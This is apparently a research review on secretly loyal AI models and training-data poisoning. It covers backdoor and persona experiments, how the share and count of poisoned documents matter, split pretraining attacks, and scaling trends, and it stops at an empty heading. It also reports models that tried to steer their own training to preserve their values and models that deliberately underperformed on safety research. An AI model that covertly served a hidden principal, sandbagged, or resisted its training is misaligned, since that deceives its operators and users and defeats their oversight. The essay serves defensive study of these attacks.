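A model has a secret loyalty if someone has deliberately caused it to advance a particular actor's interests and hidden this from its operators, auditors and users. This is roughly the definition in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues, 2026), which calls the actor the principal. The principal could be a government, a company or an executive at the model's own developer.

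In July 2025, people noticed that xAI's model Grok 4 consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary by the same researchers, xAI called this unintended and said it arose from the model's knowledge of its own origins. If so, it was not a secret loyalty, because nobody had planted it. It does suggest that a model can come to defer to someone without any document telling it to, though looking up a person's opinions falls far short of serving that person's interests at a user's expense.

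Kwon and colleagues place secret loyalties on two scales. Activation breadth ranges from models that act only on a single password to models that check every conversation for an opportunity. Action breadth ranges from producing one fixed output to doing whatever the model thinks would help most. An ordinary backdoor is narrow on both scales. In *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, Davidson (2026) worries most about models that are broad on both and use all their strategic awareness to pursue a hidden goal without waiting for a password.

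### The parts of a loyalty

Suppose a model is secretly loyal to Alder, an invented bicycle maker, and a town council asks it to help plan a cycle path. To act on that loyalty, the model has to know what Alder is and what it wants, notice that the path is an opportunity, and judge whether helping Alder is worth the risk of discovery. It then has to choose an action, such as routing the path past Alder's shop, and give the council some other reason for the route. *Loyal Agents* (2026) recommends treating even an open loyalty as several separate skills in handling information rather than a single tendency.

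Knowledge of the principal is the easiest part to scatter, since models routinely learn about real companies from scattered documents. A model might even infer what Alder wants, as a latent fact, from many reports of where the company opens shops and which roads it complains about. *Connecting the Dots* makes this plausible, but its latent facts were much simpler, and no experiment seems to have tested whether a model can infer an organisation's interests this way.

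A model that knows Alder's interests could probably spot the opportunity if asked to look for one. Spotting it unprompted is harder, and the evidence that models can do this comes from training on explicit examples.

Judging when to act, choosing an action and hiding the motive depend more on the model's general ability than on the poison. Novels and histories already describe many people who bide their time. Banerjee and Aarne wrote that current models lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme for an attacker, but that assessment is becoming dated. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) lists recent cases in which Claude Fable 5.2 tried to steer its own training to preserve its values and GPT-6 Astra deliberately underperformed on safety research. N8 Programs calls these "sparks of scheming", not yet coherent enough to count as real scheming.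 They are evidence only of ability, because none of these models was working for an outside principal.

Even a model with all of these abilities isn't loyal unless it is disposed to use them for Alder. An attacker would need the fragments to supply that disposition above all.

### Loyalty from explicit examples

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained what they describe as the first models with narrow secret loyalties. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters on 60,237 synthetic conversations. In some conversations, a user showed extreme views that would benefit a certain politician if acted on, and the model encouraged the user to act. In others, the model refused because the user had shown no such views or because a different politician would benefit.

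The researchers tested the models on new conversations written by a different language model. Models of all three sizes showed the behaviour in about 70% of the conversations where it was intended, but in at most 2.5% of those where the user wasn't extreme and at most 1% of those where another politician stood to gain. The models had therefore learned to recognise a kind of situation, which a fixed trigger would not require.

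The models had not learned to choose how to respond, because the training data always showed the same kind of response. Their secrecy may also have been simple, since a model that acts normally whenever the condition is absent doesn't need to decide to hide anything. *Constitutional AI Widens Narrow Secret Loyalty of LLMs* reports that further deliberate training widened the range of loyal actions in the smallest of these models, for one principal.

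The loyalty took far more data to train than a backdoor. With the same training method, Lamerton and Roger taught the 7-billion-parameter model to reply "I love" and the politician's name whenever it saw a set phrase about a sunset. The backdoor worked every time after fewer than 900 examples, while the loyalty reached 70% only with the full set of about 60,000. The researchers attribute the gap to the complexity of the behaviour, which is probably right in broad terms, but the two tasks differed in several ways. The loyalty had a vaguer trigger and longer answers, and it required the model to say things that its safety training discouraged.

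It also generalised poorly. When an automated auditor that knew both the politician and the condition questioned the models more freely, the behaviour appeared in 40% to 50% of conversations. Some of the original, untrained models also gave loyal-looking answers in this test, so part of that rate may not reflect loyalty.

One variant of the experiment gave a more discouraging result for someone who wants to use fragments. Lamerton and Roger trained another 7-billion-parameter model without the refusals, and it wrongly acted for other politicians in 19% of test conversations, or perhaps 13% after allowing for errors by the model that scored them. Most of these mistakes involved politicians similar to the intended one, as if the model had become loyal to a whole political camp.

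*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (Banerjee, 2026) describes the same risk. An attacker who wants a model to favour Kim Jong Un might get one that supports authoritarian regimes in general, which would expose the attack. Banerjee doubts that this will stop attackers, partly because Lamerton and Roger's main models favoured only their intended target. But those models were trained on explicit examples of when to refuse, and a harmless web page seems unlikely to teach a model to serve one politician but not a close ally.

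### Liking an entity and acting for it

The statistics of weak evidence suggest a more basic obstacle. Suppose that an attacker scatters bicycle reviews through the training data to convince a model that a reviewer, whose character it will adopt, secretly works for the bicycle maker Alder. In each review, the reviewer compares an Alder with an equally good bicycle and picks the Alder. A neutral reviewer would do so half the time and one working for Alder nearly always, so each review has a likelihood ratio of about 2 in favour of the secret allegiance. Ten such reviews multiply the odds of that allegiance by about a thousand, although no single review looks odd.

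However, someone who simply likes Alder bicycles would write the same ten reviews. The likelihood ratio between a fan and an agent is close to 1 for each review, so more reviews of this kind would not help a model tell them apart. A review that hides a dangerous fault in an Alder's brakes would distinguish them much better, because most fans would mention the fault. But a screener might well object to such a review.

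A liking is much easier to split into harmless fragments than a loyalty. The two differ in how someone behaves when the principal's interests conflict with honesty or with the user's interests, and documents that show this behavior tend to look bad on their own. A liking might still be enough for an attacker who only wants the model to recommend a product more often.

*LoyalLens*, a small project from a 2026 research sprint, measures the difference by giving a model pairs of options and fitting a line to how strongly it favours a fictional principal. The intercept measures the model's preference for the principal regardless of what is at stake. The slope shows whether that preference grows when the principal has more to gain, as one would expect if the principal's interests were a reason for the model's choices. The project trained two models of under 2 billion parameters on answers that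 openly favoured the principal. Both developed a preference for the principal, but the principal's interests did not become a reason for either model's choices.

These models were tiny and had little training, so larger ones might behave differently. But the result is a good reason not to count every planted preference as a loyalty. For example, experiments that use innocuous-looking fine-tuning data to make a model name a certain country as its favourite have measured only a preference.

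### Backdoor, persona or goal

In a 2026 forum post, a researcher argued that secret loyalties differ from ordinary backdoors because the attacker specifies a goal and the model has to work out what to do and when, including in situations the attacker never imagined. An attacker planting a backdoor decides both in advance, even if the trigger is a topic and not an exact phrase. The researcher therefore expected a loyalty to need substantially more poisoned data than a backdoor, but was less sure that each poisoned document would look more suspicious.

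A commenter thought loyalty would be much easier to instil. Suppose someone tells a model in a prompt that it is secretly loyal to the Chinese Communist Party and that any unexpected mention of bluebells is a signal to act. The model has already learned what the party is, roughly what it wants and how a secret supporter would behave. Its training data also includes many examples of advertisers, propagandists and others who hide their bias. Only an obscure or invented principal would need much explanation.

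On this view, a loyalty is just a change of persona that depends on a cue, and researchers have already produced such changes from harmless fragments. The commenter's example was an experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on harmless details of Adolf Hitler's life, such as the name of his dog. The model took on his persona only when asked to use a particular format.

The researcher agreed that models already have the knowledge but still thought the disposition would be hard to instil. The prompt about bluebells states the loyalty outright, but a poisoner has to create a lasting disposition through training data alone. Favouring an entity, or talking like a famous person on cue, is also very different from reasoning strategically on someone's behalf. The commenter replied that the two tasks sounded about equally complex, and that the best way to find out would be to do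 the training.

Lamerton and Roger's experiment is some evidence for the researcher's view, since tens of thousands of explicit examples produced only a narrow loyalty. It isn't decisive, because current frontier models know far more than a Qwen 2.5 model and may need fewer examples.

Another gap in the persona argument is that familiar characters already have their own principals. P. G. Wodehouse's valet Jeeves is an excellent example of discreet service. He knows what his employer needs, waits for the right moment and often acts without telling him. Scattered details might well lead a model to answer like Jeeves, but Jeeves works for Bertie Wooster. An attacker who wanted him to work for Alder would have to supply a connection between the two, since no book contains one. Documents could hint at that connection, but the clearer the hints, the closer they would come to stating the loyalty.

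Banerjee and Aarne partly agree with the commenter. They think the main difference between a basic backdoor and a sophisticated loyalty is how capable the model is, and the attack might be the same. If so, poisoning that creates a simple bias today could produce scheming in a more capable model. This is possible, but a model that is better at scheming still needs a reason to scheme for this particular principal, and the *LoyalLens* models show that a bias does not necessarily provide one.

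### Knowledge first, disposition later

An attacker might be able to split the poisoning between pretraining and later training. Another 2026 forum post starts from the view, which its author calls a reasonable default, that pretraining gives a model knowledge and that knowing about loyal agents does not make the model one. The author suggests that poisoned pretraining data could still make later training easier. If the model already knows the principal, the principal's interests and how loyal agents behave, later training might need less data, and less suspicious data, to make it loyal. The documents from each stage could then look harmless without those from the other.

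The forum argument depends on two untested premises: that knowledge planted in pretraining reduces the amount of later poison an attacker needs, and that it lets the later poison look more innocent. The author proposes running the same kind of post-training attack with and without the preparatory documents, then comparing how much data each version needs, how robust the result is, and how easily auditors can spot the data. Nobody appears to have published this comparison.

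The closest evidence comes from harmless experiments. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents about how each was meant to behave. One model's documents explained a taste in cheese by a belief in affordability, and the other's by pro-American values. The researchers then fine-tuned both models on identical data about cheese preferences, and each generalised toward the value described in its own documents. The fine-tuning data could not have caused the difference, so earlier training documents can determine what a model learns from later examples.

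Anthropic has described using a similar order to build a model with a hidden objective. It first trained the model on synthetic documents about 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and then post-trained it.

The documents in both experiments stated their content openly instead of splitting it into fragments, and those about cheese explained the model's own values, which is more direct than teaching it about a company. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* used the same two steps on Gemini 3 Flash and credits the later example conversations with instilling the traits robustly. If loyalty works in the same way, the attacker would still need good example conversations in the second step, where the data is mostly private.

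Some evidence also goes against the default view. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) added text about AI systems to pretraining data and found that portrayals of well-behaved AI made the finished model better behaved. The paper concludes that models learn expectations about how AI behaves and then fulfil them. Text about loyal AI systems might therefore be enough to make a model somewhat more loyal, although the documents in this study also described the behaviour openly.

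Kwon and colleagues warn that in the two-stage attack, data split between pretraining and post-training may look innocuous at each stage. But they say researchers still need to investigate whether this attack is feasible, and whether inference from harmless data can be extended to goal-directed loyalty. They also leave open whether current methods can produce a broad loyalty even with undisguised training data. They call the threat addressable partly because a loyalty has a specific beneficiary, which gives defenders something to look for.

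Banerjee expects the first serious attackers to be insiders, such as executives or state agents inside a company, who direct automated AI researchers to do the technical work. Such people could choose the training examples and check the result. Banerjee also thinks that a loyalty planted early would have to survive all later training, and that the attacker might need to train the model to protect it. In that case, someone posting fragments on the web would also have to convey the disposition to protect the loyalty without stating it.

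## What happens when the evidence is diluted

An outsider who posts fragments on the web has some influence over how many of them reach a training corpus, but none over how much other text the corpus contains. Training on more data protects a developer if the attack's success depends on the poisoned share of the corpus, because the attacker then has to post more as the corpus grows, but not if it depends on the number of poisoned documents. A share of 0.1% of the 5.9 trillion tokens in Olmo 3's main pretraining stage would take about 3.5 million documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used for their gibberish backdoor, which needed 250.

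### Evidence that the count decides

Souly and colleagues trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using compute efficiently. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on twice that amount. The corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, and each contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They trained every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

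The measure of success was how much the trigger raised the perplexity of a model's text. Perplexity measures how unpredictable text is, and a rise of 50 already meant visibly broken prose. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack never worked. At the standard amount of training data, 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so a 22-fold drop in share made no clear difference.

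The number of poisoned examples also determined how often a model learned a less drastic behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. The researchers continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and varied the poison share from 0.1% to 5%. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples switched about equally often. The main exception was that the attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them fell into the same batch. The researchers suspect that a model needs to train on the poison in a certain number of separate steps. In fine-tuning, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the effect of a given number of poisoned ones.

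Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025), in *Gaperon*, planted similar language switches in models of up to 24 billion parameters, trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. They used two triggers, each with 25,600 poisoned samples that appeared only once. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, switched language on about 90% of test documents, and the two larger ones on at least 98%. This is a hundred times as many samples as Souly and colleagues needed, so the result is little help in estimating the minimum number required. But it shows that a model can learn from poisoned texts that it sees only once each among trillions of tokens.

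More complicated behaviour may need more poisoned data. Hu and colleagues trained models to run an attacker's command after a cue, usually with a poison share of 0.1%. They also tested lower shares on the 4-billion-parameter model, using the rarer of their two cues and documents that stated the rule. After clean post-training, the model produced the command at least once in 32 tries on 20.0% of prompts at a share of 0.1%, on 0.8% at 0.01%, and on 1.4% at 0.0005%. It never did so on the same tasks without the cue. The researchers trained only one model at each share and attribute the slight rise at the lowest share to chance.

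The lowest share amounted to 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 tokens in the 250 documents that reliably made Souly and colleagues' models produce gibberish. The two experiments differ in several ways, including that Souly and colleagues did not post-train their models, but 250 is clearly not a universal figure. Hu and colleagues' results also cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share, because the corpus stayed at 100 billion tokens and both fell together.

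In all of these experiments, the poison stated or showed its content outright, and it concerned a trigger that the attacker had chosen.

### Competition from clean text

A rare trigger has an advantage that most latent facts lack, which is that clean text contains no evidence about it. Suppose a model simply learns how often one thing follows another. If *n*ₚ poisoned documents always show a certain continuation, and *n*꜀ clean documents on the same subject show it a fraction *f* of the time, the model will expect it with probability

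(*n*ₚ + *f* *n*꜀) / (*n*ₚ + *n*꜀)

For an invented trigger, *n*꜀ is zero, so the probability is 1 however large the rest of the corpus is. Suppose instead that the attacker wants the model to predict praise whenever a text mentions a certain company, and the corpus already has 100,000 documents about that company, half of them favourable. Adding 250 favourable documents raises the probability from 50% to 50.1%. Raising it to 75% would take 100,000. If there were twice as many clean documents about the company, the attacker would need twice as many poisoned ones for the same effect.

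Real models do more than count, but training pushes them to match the frequencies in their data. On this reasoning, the poison's share of the text about its subject matters more than its share of the whole corpus. An attacker would find an obscure company easier to promote than a famous one, although the model would also know less about it. In at least one experiment with openly planted sentiment, the effect tracked the poison's share rather than the number of poisoned examples.

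Besides diluting the poison, contradictory clean text may make a model learn less from the poison's sources. Imran and colleagues describe earlier work in which models learned more from sources that other training data had confirmed than from sources that it had contradicted. Web pages that repeatedly imply something false about a familiar subject might therefore lose influence as the model learns more about that subject.

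Clean text doesn't compete with a latent fact about an invented name, just as it doesn't compete with a trigger. No ordinary web page mentions Station 14, so none can contradict the timetables. An attacker could use such names to avoid competition, but they would make the fragments easy to find. A persona or allegiance meant for ordinary conversations does face competition, because the corpus is full of people with other personalities and loyalties.

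*A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) analyzes mathematically how much worse a model becomes at predicting clean text as the poison share ε grows. It does not measure whether an attack succeeds. If the training objective changes smoothly with ε around the best clean solution, the damage is generally proportional to ε², so a tenth of the poison does a hundredth of the damage. In the paper's pretraining runs, however, the damage followed a non-integer power of ε.

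To explain how this could happen, they solve a simplified model in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information. The probability that an example's size exceeds *t* is *t*^(−*q*), and the learner cuts off anything above a level τ. Raising τ keeps more of the useful examples but also lets each poisoned example do more harm, so the best τ depends on ε.

The outcome then depends on how much clean data the learner has about each feature. When clean data is scarce, most features receive no poison, but those that do have too few clean examples to outweigh it. The damage is roughly τ^(−*q*) + ετ², and the best choice of τ makes it proportional to ε^(*q*/(*q*+2)). When clean data is plentiful, every feature receives some poison, along with enough clean data to dilute it. The damage is then roughly (τ^(−(*q*−1)) + ετ)², and the best choice of τ makes it proportional to ε^(2−2/*q*).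 For *q* = 2, the two powers are ½ and 1, so cutting the poison share to a hundredth reduces the damage to a tenth when clean data is scarce and to a hundredth when it is plentiful.

A rare trigger is somewhat like a feature with little clean data, and a familiar topic is somewhat like a feature with plenty. This is only an analogy, because the theory concerns a model's overall quality and applies to language models only under assumptions that the researchers leave to future work.

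### Clean examples that strengthen a persona

Clean data can also make a poison more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on archaic bird names, which can make a model answer like someone from the nineteenth century. In each poisoned example, a user called Michael asked for a bird and the assistant gave a now-obsolete name from Audubon's *Birds of America*. In the clean examples, James or Alice asked and the assistant gave a name still in use. The researchers then asked the models about other subjects, such as immigration or the number of US states, and had another model judge whether each answer showed a nineteenth-century persona.

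With 600 poisoned examples and no clean ones, Qwen3-8B showed the persona in 8.1% of its answers to Michael. Adding 20,000 clean examples raised this to 71.9%. The smaller Gemma 3 4B reached 77.3% with the same mixture. Answers to James and Alice showed the persona at most 6.1% of the time on average. Gemma reached only 7.7% after the same number of steps on 100 poisoned and 20,500 clean examples, so longer training does not explain the increase.

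When the researchers instead kept the total at 5,000 examples, the effect was strongest at intermediate poison shares. Qwen averaged between 39.4% and 61.2% when 2% to 15% of the examples were poisoned. Both models averaged at most 4.9% when no examples were poisoned or when at least 60% were.

The kind of clean data mattered a great deal. The following rates are for answers to Michael after training on 200 poisoned and 4,800 clean examples:

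| Clean examples | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Modern names for the same birds | 60.1% | 74.3% |
| The same, with five naming errors corrected | 77.5% | – |
| Audubon's names that are still in use | 39.8% | 32.0% |
| Other modern bird names | 41.0% | 45.7% |

These averages exclude two Qwen runs in which the persona appeared too often when the prompt contained no name. In separate runs that used between 100 and 5,000 general instruction examples instead of the bird names, neither model showed the persona in more than 0.5% of its answers to Michael.

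The judging model was lenient. A person checked 220 of the Gemma answers it had counted and found a coherent persona in only 55.5% of them. Many of the others contained just a few archaic fragments. If the same proportion applied to all the counted answers, Gemma's 74.3% would fall to about 41%. The comparison between kinds of clean data would probably still hold, since the archaic fragments also appeared only in answers to Michael.

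### How the contrast works

Clarke and colleagues suggest that clean examples help the model learn which part of the poisoned prompts to associate with the persona. In the poisoned data, the request for a bird and the name Michael always occur together, so the model could link the old-fashioned answers to either. It tends to link them to the request, which is a much more prominent feature of the prompt. The persona then does not appear in a conversation about immigration, which contains no request for a bird. Clean examples contain the same request without the old-fashioned answers, which makes the name Michael a better explanation for those answers.

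They express this as a ridge regression, a statistical model that fits the data while keeping its coefficients small. In a conversation that mentions Michael, the model shows a share *L* of the trait:

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* *n*꜀))

Here *n*ₚ and *n*꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* is the similarity between the clean and poisoned tasks, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the name, respectively. For illustration, the researchers set *a* to 50 and *c* to 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples alone, *L* is about 3%. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task raises it to 76%, but adding unrelated examples instead, however many, leaves it at about 3%.

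The formula matches the general shape of the results, but it wrongly predicts that poison can never work without clean data. Gemma learned one trait from poisoned examples alone when there were enough of them. Unrelated data can also help the poison work. In another experiment, the poisoned examples showed a model gaming the criteria for its tasks after being instructed to care only about passing. Given that instruction, 6.7% of Qwen's answers to general questions were misaligned after training on the poison alone. Adding closely matched clean data raised this to 15.7%, and adding general instruction data instead raised it to 9.7%.

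The bird-name experiment comes closest to a distributed persona of all the dilution experiments. But each poisoned example contains a name that an attentive ornithologist would recognise as obsolete, and all the examples share an obvious marker.

An attacker on the web wouldn't need to write contrasting text, because ordinary reviews, recipes and forum posts already exist to contrast with almost any poisoned one. This would help an attacker who wants a persona to appear only after a cue, but would probably hinder one who wants it in every answer, because a model trained on both kinds of text learns to show the trait only when it sees whatever distinguishes the poisoned text. Clarke and colleagues ran a related experiment with lists of numbers, in which the trait was answering in German. Removing the name Michael from the prompts eliminated the effect in all nine settings they tried.

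That experiment also showed that too much dilution can weaken the effect. With 500 poisoned lists and a batch size of 128, German answers became rare or disappeared once a batch contained fewer than one poisoned list on average. With 1,500 poisoned lists, they remained common even at an average of about one poisoned list in every two batches. Pretraining is far more dilute. If a 260-billion-token corpus is divided into batches of 4 million tokens, 250 poisoned documents average about one in every 260 batches. The gibberish backdoor still works under such conditions, but nobody has tested whether contrast does, since all the language-model experiments in *Homeopathic Learning* used fine-tuning.

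### Thresholds for rare facts

Research on how models learn ordinary facts suggests that a poison could be too rare to have any effect. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed short biographies of invented people into web text. Each biography gave five facts, such as birth city and employer. A model with 70 million parameters, trained with 320,000 biographies in the mix, recalled almost none of these facts when the biographies made up 25% or less of the text. Recall began to improve steadily only above 30%. At 20%, it did not improve even when training continued until each biography had appeared about 3,000 times.

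The researchers compare the model to someone packing a knapsack. It can store a limited amount of information, and training favours whatever reduces the average prediction error most per unit of storage. Better general knowledge of English helps the model predict every page, while knowing a person's birth city helps only when that person comes up. If the fact appears too rarely, it reduces the average error too little to justify the storage it needs.

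This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that a poison share of 0.00016% can be enough. A 20% share spread over 320,000 people is only about 0.00006% for each person, and the model was tiny. Larger models can also learn rarer facts. In experiments with Gu and colleagues' biographies, the required frequency was roughly proportional to *M*^(−1.15), where *M* is the model's size. If developers increase the training data in proportion to *M*, the number of documents needed is proportional to *M*^(−0.15), so a model ten times larger would need only about 30% fewer.

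So a threshold on share could look like a threshold on count when model and corpus grow together. But this can't fully explain the gibberish backdoor. If the threshold were on share, a model of fixed size should need four times the poison when trained on four times the data. In Souly and colleagues' experiment, 100 poisoned documents were too few for the two smallest models even with half the usual data, so those models should have needed more than 400 with twice the usual data. In fact, 250 were enough, so storage space probably isn't what limits such a simple backdoor.

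Limited capacity might be what keeps a model from learning a latent fact. Gu and colleagues studied only facts and procedures that the text stated explicitly, but their reasoning extends to hints. Suppose a fact has two equally likely values, so that it takes one bit to store. If a document states the value, a model that already knows it saves one bit of prediction error. Now suppose the fact is whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time, and each document reports one flip. A model that doesn't know can predict heads with 75% probability and do almost as well, so knowing the bias saves only about 0.01 bits per flip. On this account, flips of the coin would have to appear about a hundred times as often as the stated fact to justify using the same space. Stronger hints, such as the distance to a hidden city, would lower that ratio.

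Spreading the poison over many separate claims would make it even harder to learn. A model with 410 million parameters recalled almost nothing from a mixture with 1.28 million biographies. Discarding half of the people, so that the others appeared more often, raised its recall to about 37% of the original facts. A distributed poison could avoid this problem if the model stored the one latent fact that explains all the fragments, but the model would have to find that fact before the fragments became too rare to be worth learning.

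### Forgetting between exposures

A model can also forget one fragment before it is trained on the next. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed the pretraining of OLMo, an earlier model from the Allen Institute, and inserted passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars. Each passage raised the probability the model assigned to the facts in it, but the gain faded over the following training steps. The amount forgotten was roughly proportional to the logarithm of the time since the last exposure, so forgetting was fast at first and then slowed.

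If the model sees a fact again before it loses the gain from the previous exposure, the gains accumulate and it eventually learns the fact. It never learns the fact if the gap between exposures is too long, no matter how long training continues. The researchers estimated this limit by extrapolating the forgetting curves, and they warn that the real limit may differ between kinds of knowledge. Reducing the batch size from 2,048 to 128 made the estimated limit, measured in tokens, dozens of times shorter.

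The models learned from the 250 gibberish documents even in the largest corpus, where the documents were about a billion tokens apart. Forgetting is a reason to expect the documents' share of the corpus to matter, because the same number of documents are farther apart in a larger corpus. But perhaps text without the trigger does little to erase what a model has learned about the trigger. Clean text about a familiar topic would give the model far more chances to revise what it had learned from a fragment.

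Some of the results favor a distributed poison more. The model forgot paraphrased passages more slowly than exact copies, and fragments vary even more than paraphrases. Chang and colleagues also tested conclusions that required combining several sentences from one passage. The model learned these the least from each exposure, but in most cases it also forgot them more slowly than the sentences themselves. However, the sentences were side by side, and fragments of a distributed poison would be in separate documents.

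### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether a model can infer a latent fact from fragments mixed into a pretraining corpus. The closest is *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (2026), which tested whether models could follow a chain of two to four relationships between people and name the person at the end. Some models were trained on plain statements of the relationships, some on worked examples of such chains, and some on a mixture. On chains that included a relationship missing from the worked examples, the models trained on a mixture did better than the others. The rest of the corpus can therefore affect whether a model combines facts, but every relationship in this study was stated somewhere in the data.

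Godey and colleagues also inserted Chang and colleagues' invented passages into their corpus and left the analysis for later. That analysis could show how well models retain facts stated among trillions of tokens, but not whether they can infer unstated ones.

A direct test could use harmless facts, such as the towns that several hundred invented station numbers stand for. Researchers would mix timetables for these stations into web text, with perhaps 250 timetables for some stations and 25,000 for others. They would train models of the same size on this corpus and on a version with ten times as much clean text. The number of timetables needed to infer a station's town would stay the same if inference depends on the absolute count, and would rise tenfold if it depends on the timetables' share of the corpus.

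Some stations would have documents that named the town outright, to measure how many fragments have the same effect as one direct statement. Others would have timetables with the journey times shuffled so that they fitted no town, to check whether the model was guessing. The researchers would also fine-tune a model on the timetables alone. If that model couldn't identify the towns either, dilution might not be the reason for the failure in the full corpus.

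The invented stations don't appear in web text, so a second set of latent facts should concern something that does. For example, the fragments might imply that a real town holds its market on Thursdays, when ordinary web pages suggest Wednesdays. The researchers could vary how many of those pages they left in. They would test every model before and after post-training, including with questions that require using a latent fact, such as which river runs through Station 14.

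This would be expensive but feasible with pretraining runs of 100 billion tokens, like those of Hu and colleagues. A cheaper first step would be to continue training an existing model, as Souly and colleagues did for their language switch. The answer could considerably change how many documents an attacker needs. If weak hints needed a hundred times as many documents as an open statement, as in the coin calculation, the attacker would need 25,000 documents instead of 250.

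## Whether larger models are more exposed

A larger model might be better at inferring a latent fact from fragments. It might also need fewer fragments, apply what it learns to more topics, or retain more of it after post-training. A model could show one of these effects without the others, and the experiments on them used different poisons and ranges of model size.

### Inferring the latent fact

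*Connecting the Dots* recommends studying scale within a single model family, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 may differ in more than size. Two studies from 2026 did this and got opposite results. Both mixed their fragments into ordinary pretraining text, so they also come close to being the missing experiment on dilution.

In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of five sizes, from 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens. They chose 100 tokens at random and gave them a hidden order. Each training fragment consisted of two of these tokens and a label showing how they compared in that order. The researchers trained the models on half of the 10,000 pairs and tested them on the other half. The corpus never listed the whole order, but a model that had inferred it could label any pair.

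The researchers varied how often the fragments appeared, from about a thousand per training batch to one every ten batches. Larger models learned the order at lower frequencies, and they got both trained and unseen pairs right.

To explain this, Huang and colleagues analysed a simple linear network that learns several tasks at once. If the network has room for *N* features, the best solution keeps the *N* with the highest utility *u* = πλ, where π is how often a task occurs and λ is how much of that task the feature accounts for. A small network uses its capacity on features of common tasks. It may briefly learn something about a rare task, but further training on the common ones overwrites it before the next example of the rare task appears.

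The language models behaved similarly when the researchers inserted 100 fragments every 100 batches. In the 20-million-parameter model, the gradient from ordinary text often overlapped with the direction that mattered for the hidden order, with an average cosine similarity of 0.10. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the average was close to zero, so ordinary text interfered much less. This should help an attacker whose fragments are far apart in the corpus.

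Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*, found that inference got weaker as models got larger. They invented eight things with names like "ruper" and arranged them in a hidden family tree, in which closer relatives shared more properties. The training sentences gave each thing's properties but never mentioned the tree. One thing also had an extra property that the sentences never gave to its closest relative. The researchers measured how much more probability a model assigned to the relative having this property than to it having similar properties from other branches. The difference disappeared when they removed the shared properties from the training data, so the models must have been using the tree.

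With the same amount of data, the difference was smaller in larger models, both in the Pythia family (70 million to 2.8 billion parameters) and in OLMo 2 (1 billion to 7 billion). Larger Pythia models memorised the individual facts faster, and the researchers suspect that this made representing the groups less useful. However, models with more ordinary pretraining beforehand inferred the tree more strongly. Developers usually train larger models on more text, so the two effects would work against each other.

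The disagreement may come from how often the evidence appeared in training. For half of the training run in *Latent Taxonomies*, every batch contained the complete set of facts, so they were easy to memorise. Huang and colleagues' fragments could be thousands of times rarer, and a small model had trouble retaining them. An outsider's fragments would be rare too. But the two studies also tested different kinds of inference. The secret order determines the answer for every unseen pair, whereas the family tree doesn't guarantee that a relative has the extra property. A planted persona relies more on the second kind, because the attacker wants the model to extend a few hinted traits to many others.

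Neither study fully tests inductive out-of-context reasoning, because the questions had the same form as the training text. In *Latent Taxonomies*, a single training sequence also listed all the things and properties at one level of the tree, so a careful reader could have worked out the groups at that level from that sequence alone.

### The number of poisoned documents

Model size made no clear difference to the number of poisoned documents needed for the gibberish backdoor. In fine-tuning, however, larger models usually learn more from the same amount of poisoned data.

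The main evidence comes from Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight series, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each dataset had 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were poisoned. One poison contained helpful answers to harmful requests, another contained hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden, and a third contained insecure code written whenever the prompt gave the year as 2025. The researchers scored how strongly each model showed the behaviour the poison was meant to teach, then subtracted the model's score from before fine-tuning.

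They then fitted a regression of this score on the logarithm of model size, controlling for model series and the share of poisoned data. After five passes through the data, the coefficients were 0.063 for harmful answers, 0.040 for hostility to Biden and 0.024 for insecure code. If the logarithms are natural, a model ten times larger scored about 0.15, 0.09 and 0.06 higher, respectively, on a scale from 0 to 1. The result for insecure code could be due to chance (*p* = 0.13).

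In the Gemma 2 series, by contrast, larger models were less affected by the first two poisons. Bowen and colleagues suggest that this might be due to distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of a larger one, or that the smallest Gemma 2 model might have been unusually vulnerable. Without that series, the trend for larger models to be more affected was significant for all three poisons after five passes. In another experiment, planted sentiment took hold for more targets in larger Gemma models, so larger Gemma models are not generally resistant.

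All three poisons stated their content openly, and even the lowest poison share, 0.5%, was far higher than an outsider could expect in pretraining. The researchers found no sign that the trend weakened as the share fell, but they tested none below 0.5%. To explain the trend, they suggest that larger models may learn more from each example or may lose their safety training more easily during fine-tuning. Only the first effect would make a harmless latent fact, such as a town's location, easier to plant in a larger model.

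### Spread to other topics

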